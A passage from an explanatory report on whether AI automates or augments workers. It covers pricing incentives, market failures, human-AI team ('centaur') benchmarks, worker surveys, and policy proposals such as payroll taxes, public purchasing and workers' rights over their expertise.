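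The buyer's incentives are the reverse. With per-user pricing, cutting one job saves the centre $4,100, the wage plus the licence. With per-query pricing, it saves only $3,000, because the centre pays the seller $1,000 for the queries that person used to answer. Per-user pricing therefore favours keeping people if the seller decides how much the AI does, but makes cutting jobs slightly more attractive if the buyer can decide this in the settings. Because wages are much larger than either price, pricing probably affects what sellers build more than how many people buyers employ.

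A seller that charges per user can also profit from replacing people by raising its price. If its software lets two people do the work of ten, the centre saves $32,000 a month in wages and might pay thousands of dollars for each of the two remaining licences.

### The market failures

A strong incentive to automate is a market failure only if firms automate work that people could do at a lower cost to society, or neglect tools that would be worth more. Acemoglu and colleagues believe both happen. They acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and that their impression is based on anecdotes.

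One of the failures involves workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a team produces $1 million of value a year and earns $700,000, but could earn only $500,000 in other jobs. If an AI could produce the same value for $600,000, the firm would gain $100,000 a year by replacing the team, but the team would lose $200,000. Society would be spending $600,000 to replace work that cost it only $500,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. Managers in conflict with a union may also buy automation to depend less on its members, even if it isn't the most productive choice.

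Firms can also reduce workers' share through surveillance, since managers who can enforce effort have less need to encourage it with good pay. In Colombia, the call-centre company Teleperformance used AI to analyse video from workers' homes. If someone ate at their desk or looked at a phone, the system sent their manager a screenshot.

Developers have other reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies already know how to build and market it, and may see different tools as a threat to that business. Start-ups that hope to sell their products, or themselves, to those companies tend to build automation too. A tool that teaches new expertise may take years to develop, and some workers will resist it because it requires them to change how they work.

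Acemoglu and colleagues also blame a pro-automation ideology. AI researchers have always aimed to build machines that can outthink people, and the leading AI companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An engineer who shares this goal may regard any step that still needs a person as unfinished. Buyers who expect AGI within a few years have little reason to invest in tools for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AGI distant and think it foolish to plan as if it were certain.

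### The case for leaving the choice to firms

Firms also automate because it makes things cheaper for customers. A support centre with competitors has to pass on some of its savings to its customers, most of whom are workers elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this argument. Driving a car, managing investments and measuring blood sugar all used to require considerable expertise, until automation made them cheap and easy. Few people with diabetes would want to go back to the old way to protect the jobs of the people who did the tests.

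Tools that augment workers may also be rare because they are harder to build or worth less to buyers. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it explains everything. It is hard to rule out, because a market failure would produce the same shortage.

Even if the market has failed, a government may not be able to correct it. Officials would have to know which tools help workers, which often depends on how an employer uses a tool after buying it, as with the patent examiners' search tool. The choice is harder still if, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, automating an expert's task can open a job to newcomers. Rules that protect expertise could also let established professions keep out cheaper competitors. For example, the American Medical Association has spent decades resisting proposals to let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do.

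Governments also tend to keep supporting projects that don't work. China subsidises many competing firms in the industries it favours and lets most of them fail, but Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure whether so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

These objections apply most strongly to officials picking particular tools. They are weaker against removing a tax that favours machines or funding research that no single company would pay for, since neither requires officials to predict how managers will use a product. Acemoglu does not expect governments to succeed alone. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) reports that he called for a collective effort, including a change in industry researchers' priorities.

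### Scoring a person and an AI together

Researchers' priorities depend partly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks give a model a task and score what it produces alone, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to make the model easier to work with. Andreas Haupt, a researcher at Stanford, says this is how "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily".

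One response is to test AI on work that people want to delegate. *JobBench* (2026) used a survey of workers' preferences to choose 130 tasks from 35 occupations. The best of 36 models scored 45.9 percent. Such a benchmark might lead developers to automate more of the work people dislike, but it still tests AI working without people.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose scoring a person and an AI together. They call this a centaur evaluation, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the evaluators have to specify three things: who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They can recruit people online, compare models inside a product that people already use, or run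 a public competition. The performance of a team using model i is

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone.

Suppose evaluators give aircraft technicians 20 minutes to diagnose each fault from maintenance records. The table shows invented scores out of 100.

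| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Technician alone | 50 | 50 |
| AI alone | 75 | 65 |
| Technician with AI | 77 | 88 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank Model A first, but a centaur evaluation would rank Model B first. Model B might prompt the technician to list the tests already run and show the evidence for its diagnosis, while Model A only names a fault. The technician's 20 minutes add 2 points to Model A's score and 23 to Model B's, so an airline using Model B would have more reason to keep the technician. Evaluators could also vary the time limit to measure how much each extra minute adds.

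A team can score highly even if the AI doesn't augment the person. For example, a model that scored 95 alone would also do well with a technician who only passed on its answers. The lab therefore recommends reporting all three scores. But rewarding developers for the gap between the AI's solo score and the team's score would be a mistake, because they could widen it by making the AI worse on its own.

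Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of test favour different models. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven work tasks, which they either did themselves or wrote guidance on for a weaker model that did the work. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which model had helped. On five of the seven tasks, the model that was best at doing the work was not the best at helping. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no help. But the worker in these tests was an AI, and a person might know things the assistant didn't, or ignore its bad advice.

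Testing with real people is expensive. If people's scores typically vary by 20 points and evaluators want to detect a 5-point difference between two models, they need about 250 people per model, by the same formula as for the support centres. At $50 per person for an hour, testing the 36 models in *JobBench* would cost $450,000, and the results would soon be out of date as new models appeared. Fewer people would be needed if each worked with several models, but people get better at using AI with practice. Results may also depend on who takes part, which makes them hard to reproduce. AI models that imitate human participants would be cheaper, but researchers do not yet trust them to behave enough like people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

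### What workers want and what developers build

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers imagined that an AI could do a task completely, then rated how much they would want it to, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or whose automation might threaten their jobs. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks had an average rating above 3.

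The survey also had workers choose a level of human involvement on a five-level scale. At the first level the AI handles the task alone, at the third the person and the AI are equal partners, and at the fifth the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts what was feasible. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts considered necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 percent, and less for the remaining quarter or so.

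Shao and colleagues treat ratings on this scale as a measure of how much involvement workers want, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Workers who chose equal partnership may have liked the idea, or may have thought that the AI of early 2025 could not do the task alone. Those with the second reason might answer differently today.

Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks to see what developers were building. Forty-one percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate, which they call a critical mismatch. However, those tasks make up two of the four groups in their analysis, so an even spread across the groups would have produced 50 percent. Start-ups apparently paid little attention to what workers wanted, rather than seeking out unwanted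 automation.

Even if start-ups automated only what workers want to hand over, firms might still need fewer people for the same amount of work.

Workers and developers also have different ideas about how an AI should behave. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about 171 tasks, then used GPT-4o to extend the ratings to about 10,000 tasks. The two groups disagreed most about politeness. Workers wanted AI to be straightforward, while developers intended to make it polite. The gap averaged 1.6 points on a five-point scale in the 16 sectors where the difference was significant. Workers also tended to want tolerant, practical AI, while developers planned for it to be strict and imaginative. For example, a production engineer with a faulty machine may want a short checklist but get several polite paragraphs speculating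 about the fault.

These preferences are mostly about style, and whether an AI is blunt or polite does not affect how easily a firm can replace people with it. The developers were engineers and other technical workers recruited online, and many of them may have no influence over the AI products that firms buy. A finding more relevant to jobs is that the tasks most exposed to AI tools tend to be ones that workers associate with happiness and freedom. The study also linked exposure to creativity, but the researchers did not find this link when they used only the human ratings.

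### Whether involving workers favours augmentation

Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, sellers and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI without asking the people who do them. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, whose needs differed in ways those teams might miss. The doctors made the final decision and wanted help checking the AI's suggestions. The bankers had to tell customers that an automated system had refused their loan, so they needed reasons and alternatives to pass on. People who got their shifts or tasks from an AI wanted to be able to question its decisions over time. A single explanation screen for all of them would probably help the doctors most.

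Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) based their MIT study, *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, on more than 50 interviews with academics, managers, AI experts and labour leaders. Somers, writing for MIT Sloan, reports their argument that the more workers and others affected by AI help define the problems it should solve, the more likely firms are to use it to augment workers rather than displace them. They describe how workers could take part in four stages of a tool's development, beginning with the choice of problem.

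The claim is plausible, because workers know where software goes wrong and which parts of their job depend on judgement. But the interviews did not compare firms that involved their workers with similar firms that didn't, and firms that consult their workers may have been planning to keep them anyway. The study also draws on earlier research in which participation benefited both firms and workers, but that finding does not show whether participation changes how many people a firm employs.

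Other support comes from advocates. Amanda Ballantyne, Liz Shuler and Jodi Forlizzi argue in *To Guide AI's Impact, Seek Input From Workers* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that history shows workers can improve how technology changes an industry. Shuler was then president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. Workers with a say over AI would presumably try to protect their own jobs, but they may have less reason to protect contractors or young people the firm has not yet hired, the groups that seem to have lost work first.

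### Policy proposals and what governments have adopted

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies for the United States. The four that would most directly affect what firms build and buy concern taxes, public purchasing, workers' influence and rights over expertise.

Taxes can make a machine cheaper than a worker who would cost less without them. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, so a worker who earns $60,000 costs $64,590 before benefits. If an AI did the same work for $62,000, the firm would save $2,590 by switching, although the worker would have been $2,000 cheaper without the tax. Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with 1,000 employees and one with none. The government collects far less from the second because it has no wages to tax.

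Acemoglu and colleagues want the tax system to treat spending on hiring and training people the same as spending on equipment and software. A government could do this by raising taxes on software, but that would make the AMT Assistant more expensive as well as the Aviation Maintenance Automator. Lowering payroll taxes would favour employment without anyone having to tell such tools apart, though the government would have to make up for the lost revenue. Brynjolfsson also prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies, because it can be hard to tell whether a technology complements workers or replaces them. South Korea took a small step towards equal tax treatment in 2018 by reducing a tax break for investment in automation, a change newspapers called the first robot tax. The United States went the other way in 2025, permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of most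 new equipment in the first year.

Governments can influence how AI tools are designed through what they buy, because a large customer can specify what it wants. American government insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. A school system could refuse to buy a tutoring tool that gives answers before hints. A health programme could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI, which would create a market for tools that extend what nurses can do.

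The United States has used such influence before, but to spread technology rather than make it better for workers. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that did not. The share of hospitals with these records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Another programme has subsidised internet connections in schools and libraries since the 1990s. Officials could easily check the targets of both programmes, but it would be much harder to check whether an AI tool had made a nurse's skills more valuable.

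Several countries already give workers some influence over technology. In Germany, elected works councils have had a say since 1972 over technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 they have been able to bring in an outside expert when an employer introduces AI. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty for employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, which gives workers less influence than a right to negotiate. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the United States strengthen the role of unions and other groups that represent workers, and update health and safety rules to limit intrusive monitoring.

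Five of the nine proposals affect design less directly. They would build up AI expertise in government, direct research grants towards AI that works well with people, offer prizes for useful tools, limit the power of the largest AI companies, and loosen licensing rules that stop less qualified workers from doing more with AI's help. Some of these measures already exist in part. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and more than half of American states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision.

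Giving workers rights over their expertise would address the problem the best support workers faced when an AI assistant learned from their conversations. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that few people would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them, and that workers should have more legal control over their skills and creative work. A right to payment could encourage experts to keep contributing new solutions, but it would also make the assistant more expensive, which might harm the novices who gain most from it. It is also unclear who should own a good reply that a worker wrote on the employer's time, using tricks learned from colleagues.

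The rights that exist so far mostly protect creative work. A 2019 European Union directive lets copyright holders opt out of having companies analyse their work with software for commercial purposes. The contracts that ended Hollywood's 2023 strikes require studios to get actors' consent before making digital replicas of them, and bar studios from forcing writers to use AI. The writers' contract did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts. A support worker whose chats train an AI generally has no comparable protection.
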